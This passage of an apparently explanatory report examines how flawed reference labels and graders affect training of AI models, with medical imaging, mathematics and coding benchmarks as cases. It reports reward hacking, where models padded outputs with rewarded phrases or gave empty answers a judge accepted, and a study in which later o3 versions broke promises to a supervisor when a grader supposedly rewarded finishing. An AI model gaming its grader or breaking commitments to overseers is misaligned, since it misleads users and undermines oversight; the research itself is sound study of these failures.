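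Something similar could happen with stock phrases in archived reports. If a similarity grader gives credit for "clinical correlation is recommended", the model can add the sentence to a good report, much as it added "Certainly" to a good calculation. "No acute abnormality" is riskier, because a model that writes it will usually leave out any findings. This may have happened when Gundersen and colleagues trained the chest X-ray model on RadGraph-F1 and its reports got shorter.

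Egashira and colleagues found that using a perfect grader on one step in ten was enough to turn the stalls into delays. To prevent the collapse, they had to use it on every second step, and in most cases the model still kept the rewarded phrase.

### Evidence from 58 studies

Gupta and Joshi find the same division in the wider literature. Random errors mostly slow learning, while false positives that the model can trigger cause stalls or collapse. In one study, a language model acting as judge tended to approve answers that opened with a phrase announcing reasoning. By the end of training, 94 per cent of the trained model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". In another study, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly because the model had learned to give empty answers, which the judge accepted.

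Systematic errors that the model can't trigger do less damage. One team trained a model on programming problems whose tests let some wrong programs pass. These tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on new problems changed by only 0.20.

The type of grader affects which errors are common. Rules that match an answer against a key mostly err by rejecting right answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5 per cent were right and had usually been rejected because their wording or notation differed from the key. Language models acting as judges tend to accept wrong answers instead. So a developer who replaces a strict matching rule with a judge may exchange errors that slow training for errors that the model being trained can exploit.

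Gupta and Joshi also warn that a grader's accuracy can change during training because the model's outputs change. They recommend measuring the grader's errors on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. The evidence is narrow, however, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Applying the conclusions to radiology reports or court judgments is reasonable but still an inference.

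### The dispute over robustness

Some researchers have concluded that reinforcement learning tolerates a lot of error. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which a Qwen model scored 4.82 per cent before training on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. It scored 75.85 per cent after training with correct rewards, and 72.02 per cent after training with the rewards flipped on 40 per cent of questions. Shao and colleagues reported that a model trained entirely on wrong answers came within 5 points of one trained on right answers.

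Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked the answers that Shao's team had used as wrong ones. In a first sample of 20, eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers but the key listed only one, and in others the checking program had failed to recognise the right answer in a different format. Using GPT-5 models and manual checks, they removed 16.4 per cent of the data, leaving 12,769 problems with wrong answers.

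A model trained on the remaining wrong answers scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than the same model trained on right answers. It did about as well as a model rewarded only for putting any answer in a box. The wrong answers were easy to learn because they came from the model's own earlier mistakes. During training, it earned 149 per cent more reward from them than from the right answers.

Zhu and Kang then studied errors made by people. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions about databases with queries meant to answer them. One researcher proposed corrections and another checked them, and 372 of the 600 examples (62 per cent) needed correcting. The grader gave a reward of 1 if the model's query returned the same result as the reference query. Suppose a question asks how many customers placed an order, but the reference query counts the orders. The model then earns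 the full reward for counting orders and nothing for correctly counting customers.

The team trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original examples and on the corrected ones. They tested them on separate questions whose errors others had already corrected. Accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original examples than after training on the corrected ones. An algorithm that adjusts rewards for known error rates didn't reliably recover the lost accuracy.

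### How the results fit together

The reward formula explains much of the disagreement. If a grader flips 40 per cent of rewards at random, *p* and *n* are both 0.4 and the signal is 0.2, which is weak but positive. At 50 per cent the signal is zero, and Lv and colleagues' model learned nothing at that rate. When a reference answer is wrong, by contrast, the right answer to that question never earns a reward and one particular wrong answer always does. If the model already tends to make that mistake, training reinforces it.

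The results on mathematics are also closer than the papers' conclusions suggest. Lv and colleagues' model lost 3.8 points on MATH-500 with 40 per cent of its rewards flipped. Zhu and Kang's models lost at least a little over 3 points when half of the reference answers were wrong. The teams used different models and methods, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. It is partly a matter of judgement whether losses of this size show that training is robust to the errors or that the errors are destructive.

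The effect of flawed rewards also depends on the model. In Lv and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30 per cent of rewards flipped, although the formula predicts slower learning. By contrast, completely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Given the first 60 per cent of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B can reproduce the rest in 54.6 per cent of cases, so it had probably seen many of the problems before, and almost any reward can look useful when a model has already seen the test.

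The database experiment is the better guide for archived records because its errors were human mistakes rather than errors added at random. It isn't a perfect match, since people wrote those queries for a dataset rather than as part of their ordinary work.

### Old and corrected labels in medicine

A similar comparison exists for MedCalc-Bench, in which a model reads a patient's notes and computes a clinical score, such as one for bleeding risk. To produce the references, GPT-4 extracted the relevant facts from the notes and scripts applied the formulas, so these references are not archived records either.

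Many of the resulting errors are systematic. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) reports more than 20 errors in the scripts. One script converted doses from fentanyl patches with a factor of 0.13, but the current US guideline gives 2.4. A model rewarded for matching that script would learn to understate the opioid dose about 18-fold for every patient with a patch.

Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, recomputed the reference labels. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro five times on each case without showing it the old label, and generally kept a new label if at least four runs agreed. By this method, at least 27 per cent of the test labels were wrong or impossible to compute from the notes. Three physicians then divided up 50 of the most disputed cases and worked out the scores themselves. Their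 scores matched the new labels in 37 cases and the old labels in 10.

The team then trained two copies of Qwen3-8B on the same 4,593 cases, one with the old labels and one with the new. Both copies started at 28 per cent on the physicians' 50 cases. Late in training, the copy with the old labels averaged 38.4 per cent and the copy with the new labels 51.9 per cent. On a broader set of 887 cases, they scored 62.6 and 71.4 per cent, although that comparison favours the second copy because both were scored against the new labels.

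The 13.5-point gap on the physicians' cases is larger than it would be on typical cases, because Ye and colleagues picked those on which the old and new labels differed most. Only one physician answered each case, and the experiment used a single model. Still, the two training runs differed only in their labels, so this is unusually direct evidence that correcting references improves the trained model.

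Training on the old labels still improved the model by about 10 points on cases where most of those labels were wrong. The model presumably learned something general about reading notes and applying formulas from the many training cases with correct labels.

### Which errors spread to new cases

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) examines which of a grader's errors a model repeats on new questions. In 814 training runs, two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters learned to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. Some of the graders were language models without an answer key.

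Errors about single answers mostly did not spread to other questions. A lenient judge sometimes rewarded a wrong answer, and the model memorised it. On the training questions, the rate at which a judge accepted wrong answers from the model it had trained was 34 percentage points higher than the rate for other judges. On new questions, it was only 3 points higher.

Errors in judging a few questions can affect a model's answers to many others of the same kind. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B could name the capitals of 187 former states, such as Yugoslavia, that were not among its training questions. The 750 training questions included 12 about other former states' capitals that it answered correctly, but a strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the model answered "I don't know" for 98 per cent of the 187 capitals. It still named the capitals of present-day countries such as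 Kazakhstan.

To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance changed only the 12 verdicts. In one version, the grader accepted as many answers overall as the answer key did, and the model refused 5 per cent of questions about former capitals when the grader accepted all 12 answers and 90 per cent when it rejected them all. The model's overall accuracy and its rate of saying "I don't know" gave little sign that it had stopped answering most questions in this category.

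Training also affected the form of the model's answers to new questions. When the grader favoured long answers, these became longer in all eight runs.

If archived records work the same way, a single overlooked fracture has little effect on how the model reports other X-rays, but a habit of leaving out enlarged hearts could spread to new patients' reports even if it affected only a small share of the training cases. Institutional style should spread most easily, because the model can reproduce a hospital's headings and stock phrases whatever the image shows. The 12 answers don't establish a general threshold, because the experiment used short factual questions and, unlike the training of most report-writing models, rewarded abstaining.

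### When a model can surpass its references

A model can do better than its references if their errors cancel out. Suppose three reviewers each judge a case correctly 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896.

The majority is therefore right 89.6 per cent of the time. If the reviewers all make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 80 per cent.

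An archive usually has only one report for each X-ray, but a model learns from the reports on many similar X-rays, so its most probable reading can in effect be the majority reading. Suppose radiologists miss a certain kind of fracture one time in five, at random. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches the model to give the correct reading a probability of about 0.8, and a user who always takes the most probable reading gets the correct one every time. If radiologists miss the fracture four times in five, the same user gets the wrong one every time.

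Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the favourable case with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained models to predict the next move in games between players below a certain rating. Two models, one trained on players rated up to 1,000 and the other on players rated up to 1,300, each reached a rating of around 1,500 when they almost always played their most probable move. Weak players don't all make the same mistakes, so the most common move is often better than any one player's choice.

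The gain depended on how the model chose its moves. If it picks moves at random according to its learned probabilities, it blunders about as often as the players did. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, such a model can't beat the best of its sources.

A third model, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training games were less varied, and they found somewhat less variation in the moves played from common positions. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds that a model can also surpass its sources by relying on different experts for different subjects or by combining what separate experts know. Both methods also need varied sources.

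More sources don't help if they share an error. Yue and Vance replaced the single judge with a majority vote of five, but their two models still lost 85 and 95 per cent of the capitals of former states because the judges doubted the same answers. Radiologists who trained in the same department and use the same template may be no more independent than those judges.

### Strong models and weak supervisors

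A model can sometimes surpass even a single flawed source. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes the experiment that began this line of research. In 2023, Burns and colleagues trained a GPT-4-level model on the answers of a much weaker GPT-2-level model. The stronger model outperformed its supervisor and recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between them. Researchers call this *weak-to-strong generalization*.

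Part of the explanation is that the stronger model may be unable to reproduce some of its supervisor's mistakes. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes earlier work in which the gain grew with the mismatch between the two models. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) show mathematically that, for a simple class of models, the trained model filters out the errors it can't represent and inherits the rest. In one of their examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two situations. The trained model's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending only on whether it can represent the supervisors' largest error.

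Stronger models may not overcome the flaws in their archives, because some of those flaws are systematic. A random typing error is unrelated to the image, so no model can learn to predict it from the image. But a capable model can easily learn a hospital's habit of not mentioning an enlarged heart unless it has changed, and a stronger model may learn it more accurately than a weak one. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) points out that research on weak-to-strong generalization generally assumes clean data, whereas real supervisors and datasets often have systematic biases.

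Li and Cai also prove that comparing flawed supervisors with one another reveals how their errors differ, but not the error they have in common. To detect that shared error, a developer needs at least some correct labels.

### Reporting the truth or predicting the record

A model that can detect a small fracture may still not report it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the general problem with a model trained to predict what cameras will show. Developers use the model to choose actions that lead to good-looking results, but some actions would tamper with the cameras so that the picture looks fine while something has gone badly wrong. The model may represent the tampering internally, and the developers want it to report this.

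Suppose a model is trained to answer questions about pictures, using people's answers as references. It could fit those references by reporting what is true or by predicting what a person looking at the picture would say. As long as the people are right, both strategies give the same answers, so the training signal doesn't favour the truthful one.

When the archive is flawed, training favours a model that reproduces its errors over one that reads the images correctly. In the earlier example of 1,000 X-rays, a model that reports every fracture agrees with 960 of the references. A model that predicts what the radiologist would write never mentions a small fracture and agrees with 990. This second model would also score higher when tested against new reports from the same hospital. If the images gave some clue to which radiologist was on duty, it could score higher still by learning which radiologists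 tend to mention small fractures.

Yue and Vance's experiment is a small example of training that changes a model's answers without erasing its knowledge. When they blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital for 94 per cent of the former states whose capitals it had previously refused to give. The answers were easy to recover because the refusals used a single known phrase, whereas a report that omits a fracture contains no such phrase to block.

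A model might also learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. The researchers fine-tuned copies of each version on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other set, these preferences were swapped. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed that tool to finish.

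| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed preference made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points later on. The team found the same trend in harmless coding style choices. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership, but changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

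Højmark and colleagues planted these beliefs deliberately and didn't use archived records, but their experiment suggests how flawed references could do more harm as training continues. If a model has learned to follow its grader and can infer that the grader compares its reports with a hospital's old ones, it may leave out whatever that hospital's radiologists usually leave out, even when the user asks for a complete list of findings.

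## How flawed references are found

Developers usually test a trained model on records set aside before training. This held-out test catches a model that has only memorised its training cases, but not one that has learned the archive's mistakes, because the test records contain the same mistakes.

### Why agreement is misleading

Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture. Let *a* be the share of cases the model gets right and *r* the share of references that are right. If their errors are independent, the model agrees with the reference when both are right or both are wrong:

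agreement = *ar* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*).

Suppose 90 per cent of the references are right. A model that is right 95 per cent of the time agrees with them in 86 per cent of cases (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86). A model that copies the references perfectly is right only 90 per cent of the time, but it agrees with them in every case and so scores 14 points higher on the held-out test.

Medical statisticians know this as the problem of an imperfect reference standard. They evaluate a new diagnostic test by comparing it with an established one, which also makes mistakes. If they know the established test's error rates, they can work backwards to the new test's accuracy. For the simple case above, the correction is

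*a* = (agreement − (1 − *r*)) / (2*r* − 1),

which gives (0.86 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.95.

Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, compared two ways to correct a test's measured accuracy when the reference is flawed. In one example, doctors checked a cell test for precancerous changes against a biopsy that finds 74 per cent of cases and correctly clears 91 per cent of healthy patients. The cell test appeared to detect 65 per cent of cases. The first correction raised this to 89 per cent and the second lowered it to 50 per cent. In simulations, the first correction was accurate when the two tests' errors were independent, except when the disease was very rare or very common. Both corrections failed when the two tests tended to make the same mistakes.

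A model trained on an archive is likely to repeat the archive's mistakes. For the model that copies every reference, the correction gives an accuracy of 112.5 per cent, which is obviously wrong. Partial copying is harder to notice. Suppose 10 of 100 references are wrong, and a model repeats five of those errors and makes nine of its own. It agrees with 86 references, so the correction again gives an accuracy of 95 per cent, but the model is right in only 86 per cent of cases. A developer therefore needs evidence about the references themselves.

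### Checking the source

The most direct method is to compare a sample of references with the evidence they describe. An earlier section described two such comparisons for chest X-rays. *Factors affecting the labelling accuracy of brain MRI studies* reports another from King's College Hospital in London, where specialists re-examined 500 randomly chosen brain scans and compared their findings with labels taken from the original reports.

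The report labels separated normal scans from abnormal ones very well, detecting 98.7 per cent of the abnormal scans. They also detected more than 90 per cent of tumours and other masses. But they detected fewer than 80 per cent of cases in four of the 12 categories, including haemorrhage and hydrocephalus (a build-up of fluid in the brain). The same archive could therefore be a good reference for a model that sorts scans by urgency but a poor one for a model that lists every haemorrhage.

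The hospital's specialists suggested two reasons for the omissions. As with the chest X-rays, some findings didn't matter for the referring doctor's question, such as one or two tiny bleeds in an older patient. Radiologists may also miss a second problem because they are concentrating on the one the doctor asked about. Checking only the reports would not have revealed either kind of omission. Three specialists labelled 2,000 of the reports and all agreed in 95.3 per cent of cases, but that figure measured only their agreement about what the text said.

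Checking references takes much less work when the source is a text. *Evaluating Encoder and Decoder Models for Extended Clinical Concept Recognition* tested models that pick out medical terms in Japanese case reports. The researchers compared the reference labels for 200 cases with the original text and found that eight cases (4 per cent) needed correction. Most of the corrections added a missing expression or changed where an expression began or ended. With a sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly be from 2 to 8 per cent.

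Having a second reader review the original evidence can reveal an error that every report in the archive shares, which makes it the most valuable method in this section. It is slow, and it works only if the evidence still exists. A scan is usually on file, but a past physical examination can't be reviewed, and a court's archive may hold the judgment without the testimony. The second reader can also be wrong, especially without the earlier scans that the original radiologist had.

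### Several experts

A single expert who rereads the images adds new errors, so developers often ask several to judge each case independently. For two people, they usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, the statistic that appeared in earlier sections:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which they agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected if each gave the same number of positive answers but distributed them at random.

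Suppose two radiologists each report a fracture in 10 of 100 X-rays, with five X-rays in common. They also agree that 85 X-rays show no fracture, so they agree in 90 per cent of cases. They would agree by chance in 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82 per cent. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, which describes their agreement much better than 90 per cent does, because they agreed on only half of the fractures each of them reported.

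Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of labels. In *Inter- and Intra-Observer Agreement When Using a Diagnostic Labeling Scheme*, six radiologists labelled the same 100 chest X-rays twice. They agreed more on broad labels that describe what is visible than on specific labels that interpret it. For some labels, radiologists didn't agree well with their own earlier answers.

#### Voting and discussion

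When experts disagree, a developer can take a majority vote or have them discuss the case and try to settle it, which is called adjudication. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) compared these approaches on 1,100 chest X-rays from India. Two separate panels of three radiologists read each image, then exchanged anonymous comments online within their panel for up to two rounds.

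The study used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how closely two individual radiologists, or the two panels, agreed. This statistic is related to kappa and works when the group of readers changes. "Any reader" means that the panel's answer was positive if at least one of its three readers saw the finding.

| Finding | Individuals | Majority vote | Any reader | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
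| Airspace opacity | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Edema | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

Radiologists disagreed about fractures because some of them had overlooked one. Once a colleague pointed it out, the others usually accepted it, so a majority vote would have discarded correct observations. With edema, they mostly disagreed about how much fluid was enough to count. Discussion also helped with edema, and more often ended with the panel deciding that the patient didn't have it. Nodules remained difficult, partly because one panel was more inclined to hedge.

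Adjudication is laborious. Each panel needed at least three readings of every image and sometimes nine, although two rounds settled 88 per cent of the disagreements. Panels that agree closely can also be wrong, since they may share an error.

#### Who is on the panel

Even when five radiologists set a reference label by majority vote, the result can depend on which five are chosen. Abdalla and Fine (2023), in *Hurdles to Artificial Intelligence Deployment*, studied 500 X-rays from the CheXpert test set that eight radiologists had labelled. They repeatedly drew five of the eight, took the majority answer as the reference, and measured how well the resulting reference sets agreed. According to the data card *CheXpert chest radiograph test annotations* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and Ko, 2019), agreement was above 90 per cent for pneumothorax and medical devices but low for pneumonia and consolidation.

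A reference label decided by majority vote can depend on which radiologists are on the panel. There are 56 ways to choose a panel of five from eight radiologists. If three of the eight see pneumonia on an X-ray, 10 of the 56 panels have a majority for it. If four see it, 28 panels do, so a randomly chosen panel is equally likely to label the X-ray as pneumonia or not. If only two see it, no panel can have a majority for it.

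Abdalla and Fine recommend publishing measures of disagreement with a dataset and, where appropriate, using *soft labels*, which record disagreement as a number such as 0.5. Both require keeping the individual answers. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, a 2026 evaluation of software that reads head scans, kept only the readers' agreed answers. Its researchers couldn't calculate how often the readers had disagreed, so they had to estimate the effect of reference errors by assuming a range of error rates.

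### Statistical detection of unusual labels

Experts can't reread a million images, so it helps to know which labels to check. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a method that uses a model's predictions to find suspicious labels. The developer divides the dataset into, say, four parts, trains a model on three of them and has it predict the labels in the fourth. Repeating this for each part gives every case a prediction from a model that never trained on it.

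The method then sets a threshold for each label. The threshold for "fracture" is the average probability of a fracture that the models gave to the X-rays labelled "fracture". The method flags an X-ray labelled "no fracture" as suspicious if the models gave it a probability of a fracture that reaches this threshold. If a case reaches the thresholds for several labels, the method picks the most probable of those labels.

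Here is an invented example with 1,000 X-rays, in which the threshold is 0.7 for "fracture" and 0.9 for "no fracture".

| Label in the archive | Reaches the fracture threshold | Reaches the no-fracture threshold | Reaches neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture (100) | 60 | 15 | 25 |
| No fracture (900) | 40 | 760 | 100 |

The method flags 55 labels. To estimate the total number of errors, it assumes that cases which reached neither threshold are mislabelled at the same rate as the clear cases in their row. Of the 75 clear cases labelled "fracture", 15 (20 per cent) look wrong, which implies 20 errors in the full 100. Of the 800 clear cases labelled "no fracture", 40 (5 per cent) look wrong, which implies 45 errors in the full 900. The archive therefore has an estimated 65 wrong labels, of which 45 are missed fractures.

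The method needs few resources, and Northcutt and colleagues published free software for it. They used it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and estimated that 645 pictures of missiles had the label "projectile". A missile is a projectile, so this looks more like the result of overlapping categories than of careless labelling, but it is still useful to discover.

#### What it misses

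Confident learning works well on isolated mistakes. If a radiologist overlooks a large fracture that colleagues nearly always report, a model trained on the colleagues' cases will assign a high probability of fracture, so the recorded label of no fracture will stand out.

The method's mathematics assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the correct label and not on anything else about the case. The earlier example, in which radiologists left out 40 of 50 small fractures, violates this. Suppose the archive also has 100 large fractures, all reported. A model that has learned these habits gives large fractures a probability of about 1 and small ones about 0.2. The average over the 110 X-rays labelled "fracture" is

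(100 × 1 + 10 × 0.2) / 110 = 0.93.

A small fracture with a probability of 0.2 comes nowhere near this threshold, so the method flags none of the 40 omissions.

The method can still work when the error rate is high. If radiologists left out four in five fractures of every size, all fractures would get a probability of about 0.2, and the threshold would fall to 0.2 as well. The method could still find the omissions if the probabilities were accurate. It fails when radiologists habitually leave out some kinds of fracture but not others, or when nobody ever reports the finding, so the archive has no correct examples to learn from.

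### Language models that reread the reports

A reference can also be wrong because software misread an accurate report. Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, looked for such errors in CT-RATE, a large public collection of chest CT scans. Each scan has labels for 18 abnormalities, taken from its report. GPT-5.4 read 24,434 reports and relabelled each abnormality as present or absent. It had to rely only on the report, not on general medical knowledge.

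On average, the new labels matched the old ones in 96.4 per cent of cases, with a kappa of 0.884. Agreement was much lower for lymphadenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes), at 79.4 per cent with a kappa of only 0.309. This category accounted for about a third of all disagreements. Many reports mentioned small lymph nodes that weren't clearly abnormal, and these had originally been labelled as enlarged.

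Radiologists then checked samples of the disagreements against the reports.

| Sample of disagreements | GPT-5.4 right | Old label right | Both acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lymphadenopathy (100) | 91 | 8 | 1 |
| Other categories (100) | 72 | 25 | 3 |

For lymphadenopathy, replacing the old labels would clearly be an improvement. In the other categories, a developer who accepted every change would introduce about one new error for every three corrected, which is a good reason to use the model's answers to select cases for review.

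On 100 randomly chosen reports, the overall gain was small. The old labels had an average F1 of 93.8 per cent when measured against radiologists' labels, GPT-5.4's had 95.1, and a majority vote of three language models reached 96.0. The margins of error overlap, so this test doesn't establish how much better the new labels are overall. Yamagishi and colleagues didn't train a model on the new labels.

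The main strength of this approach is scale, since a few radiologists could not reread 24,434 reports so quickly. Its main weakness is that the language model had no access to the scans. If a radiologist overlooked a nodule, the report doesn't mention it, and GPT-5.4 correctly marks it as absent from the report. Under its instructions, the model also counted possible findings as present, so hedged findings still became positive labels.

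### Agents and engineers

When the records are software, an auditor can run the code as well as read it. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Pro, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks, which its developers built from changes to real software projects. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI first ran an automatic filter over each task's instructions, its tests and models' attempts to solve it. The filter flagged 286 tasks, which then went through two separate reviews.

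In one review, AI agents investigated each task with access to the project's code. They could run the tests, see how models had failed and check whether the existing code answered a question that the instructions left open. Access to the code was important because a requirement that looks arbitrary in the instructions can be obvious to a programmer who reads the neighbouring files. Several agents examined each task independently, and a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. In total, 200 tasks were judged broken, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark.

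In the other review, five experienced software engineers examined each flagged task. They formed their own opinion from the instructions, the tests and the gold patch before looking at the automatic analysis. This order reduces the risk that reviewers simply agree with the analysis. The engineers judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1 per cent.

The problems fell into four main groups:

- tests that insisted on details the instructions had not specified
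- instructions that left out requirements a programmer couldn't reasonably infer
- tests that checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass
- instructions that pointed towards the wrong behaviour

The engineers' categories for why a task was broken overlapped with the agents' in 74 per cent of cases. This figure does not measure agreement on whether a task was broken. The engineers tended to find several faults in one task. The largest difference was over tests that checked too little, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1 per cent. OpenAI concluded that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken.

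That estimate could be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. Weak tests may be especially easy for a filter to miss, because nothing looks wrong when a bad patch passes, whereas an overly strict test makes good patches fail, which leaves something to investigate.

These problems were hard to see from the pass rate. A model that passes 80.3 per cent of 731 tasks solves about 587. By the agents' count only 531 tasks were sound, so such a model must have passed at least 56 broken ones, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. It could have passed them because the tests were weak, because it happened to meet an unstated requirement, or because it had memorized the original change.

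According to OpenAI, the issues and code changes were written for people working together, often over long discussions. The description, merged code and tests were not meant to form a self-contained exercise. A programmer writes tests to confirm that a particular change works, and has no reason to make them accept every other valid solution.

An audit helps other developers only if they can see it. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Benchmark publishers would have to release the audit's results, the hidden requirements that their tests assume, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaned set of tasks. This information would also help anyone training a model on similar tasks.

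### Comparing hospitals, periods and writers

Comparing records from different places can reveal local reporting habits. *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification* did this without new expert labels, by running two labelling programs, the CheXpert labeller and CheXbert, on reports from MIMIC-CXR and the US Veterans Affairs health system. The programs' disagreement rate for enlarged hearts was 39.1 per cent on the MIMIC-CXR reports and 13.7 per cent on the Veterans Affairs reports. For atelectasis, the rates were 10.1 and 0.7 per cent. Radiologists in the two systems probably describe these conditions differently.

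Differences in how often a finding appears are harder to interpret. The programs found atelectasis in 19.5 per cent of MIMIC-CXR cases and 9.8 per cent of Veterans Affairs cases, but the patients may have been different.

One way to separate the two explanations is to train a model on each hospital's records and run both models on the same X-rays. Suppose the first model flags an enlarged heart in 150 of 1,000 images and the second in 60. The patients are identical, so the gap must come from what the models learned. It could still reflect differences between the hospitals' scanners, but *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* (2020), a large comparison of chest X-ray datasets, found evidence that models did poorly on other hospitals' data because of differences in labels rather than images. It also found models that scored well but whose predictions disagreed.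 A radiologist could then examine the images on which the two hospitals' models differ to see which hospital's habit fits them better.

The same approach works within one archive. If reports mention a normal heart much more often from the month a hospital introduces a new report template, the template is a more likely cause than a change in patients' hearts. Comparing writers works best when cases are assigned almost at random, as with the immigration judges in the previous sections. Otherwise, a radiologist may report more fractures because they work nights in the emergency department and see more of them.

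Comparisons are cheap, but they don't reveal which side is right, and they can't expose a habit that every hospital shares.

### Choosing a method

The best method depends on the suspected flaw.

| Suspected flaw | Best check |
|---|---|
| The label misstates the record | Have a language model reread the text, and an expert review the disagreements |
| An isolated wrong label | Use confident learning to select cases, then check the source |
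| A finding that the whole archive tends to omit | Have experts read the original evidence without seeing the record |
| A local convention or house style | Compare institutions, or see whether the tests reject other correct solutions |
| Missing context | Ask whether a person with only the model's input could produce the reference |
| A defensive hedge | Compare the wording with second readings and patients' outcomes |
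| A case on which experts differ | Collect independent judgments and record the split |

Cheap methods are most useful for choosing which cases experts should review first. Experts should also review a random sample of the rest, because otherwise nobody learns what the cheap methods missed. For SWE-bench Pro, engineers could examine 100 of the 445 tasks that the filter passed. If they found no broken tasks, OpenAI could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 per cent of the 445 were broken. If they found ten, the estimated share of broken tasks in the whole benchmark should rise by about six percentage points.

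## How flawed references are repaired or replaced

A developer who has found flaws in an archive can leave the references as they are and adjust the reward to allow for the errors. The other remedies change the archive by deleting bad references, rewriting them, or keeping only the cases and getting new references from experts or later events. Changing more of the archive can remove more flaws, but it also tends to cost more and can introduce new flaws.

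### Correcting the reward

According to the earlier formula, a grader that rewards a share *p* of wrong outputs and rejects a share *n* of right ones gives an average reward of *p* + (1 − *p* − *n*) × true reward. A developer who knows both rates can solve this for the true reward:

corrected reward = (observed reward − *p*) / (1 − *p* − *n*).

If *p* is 0.1 and *n* is 0.3, an observed reward of 1 becomes 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, and an observed reward of 0 becomes −0.1 / 0.6, or about −0.17. On average, these corrected rewards match those of a perfect grader. A right output gets 1.5 in 70 per cent of cases and −0.17 in the rest, which averages 1, and a wrong output gets 1.5 in 10 per cent of cases and −0.17 in the rest, which averages 0.

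*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) shows that the correction has no effect on ordinary GRPO.

| | Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| Corrected | 1.5, 1.5, −0.17, −0.17 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |

The correction shifts all the rewards by the same amount and stretches them by the same factor. Subtracting the mean removes the shift, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the stretch.

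El Mansouri and colleagues tried two ways to avoid this problem. One skips the division, as the variant Dr. GRPO does. The other divides by an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation. To estimate *p* and *n*, they set aside a fifth of the training problems and tested the graders on a mix of right answers and deliberately spoiled ones. With two existing reward models as graders, the corrections raised accuracy on school mathematics problems by 2.3 to 6.7 percentage points. On programming problems, the gains were 1.5 points for one model and 0.1 for another.

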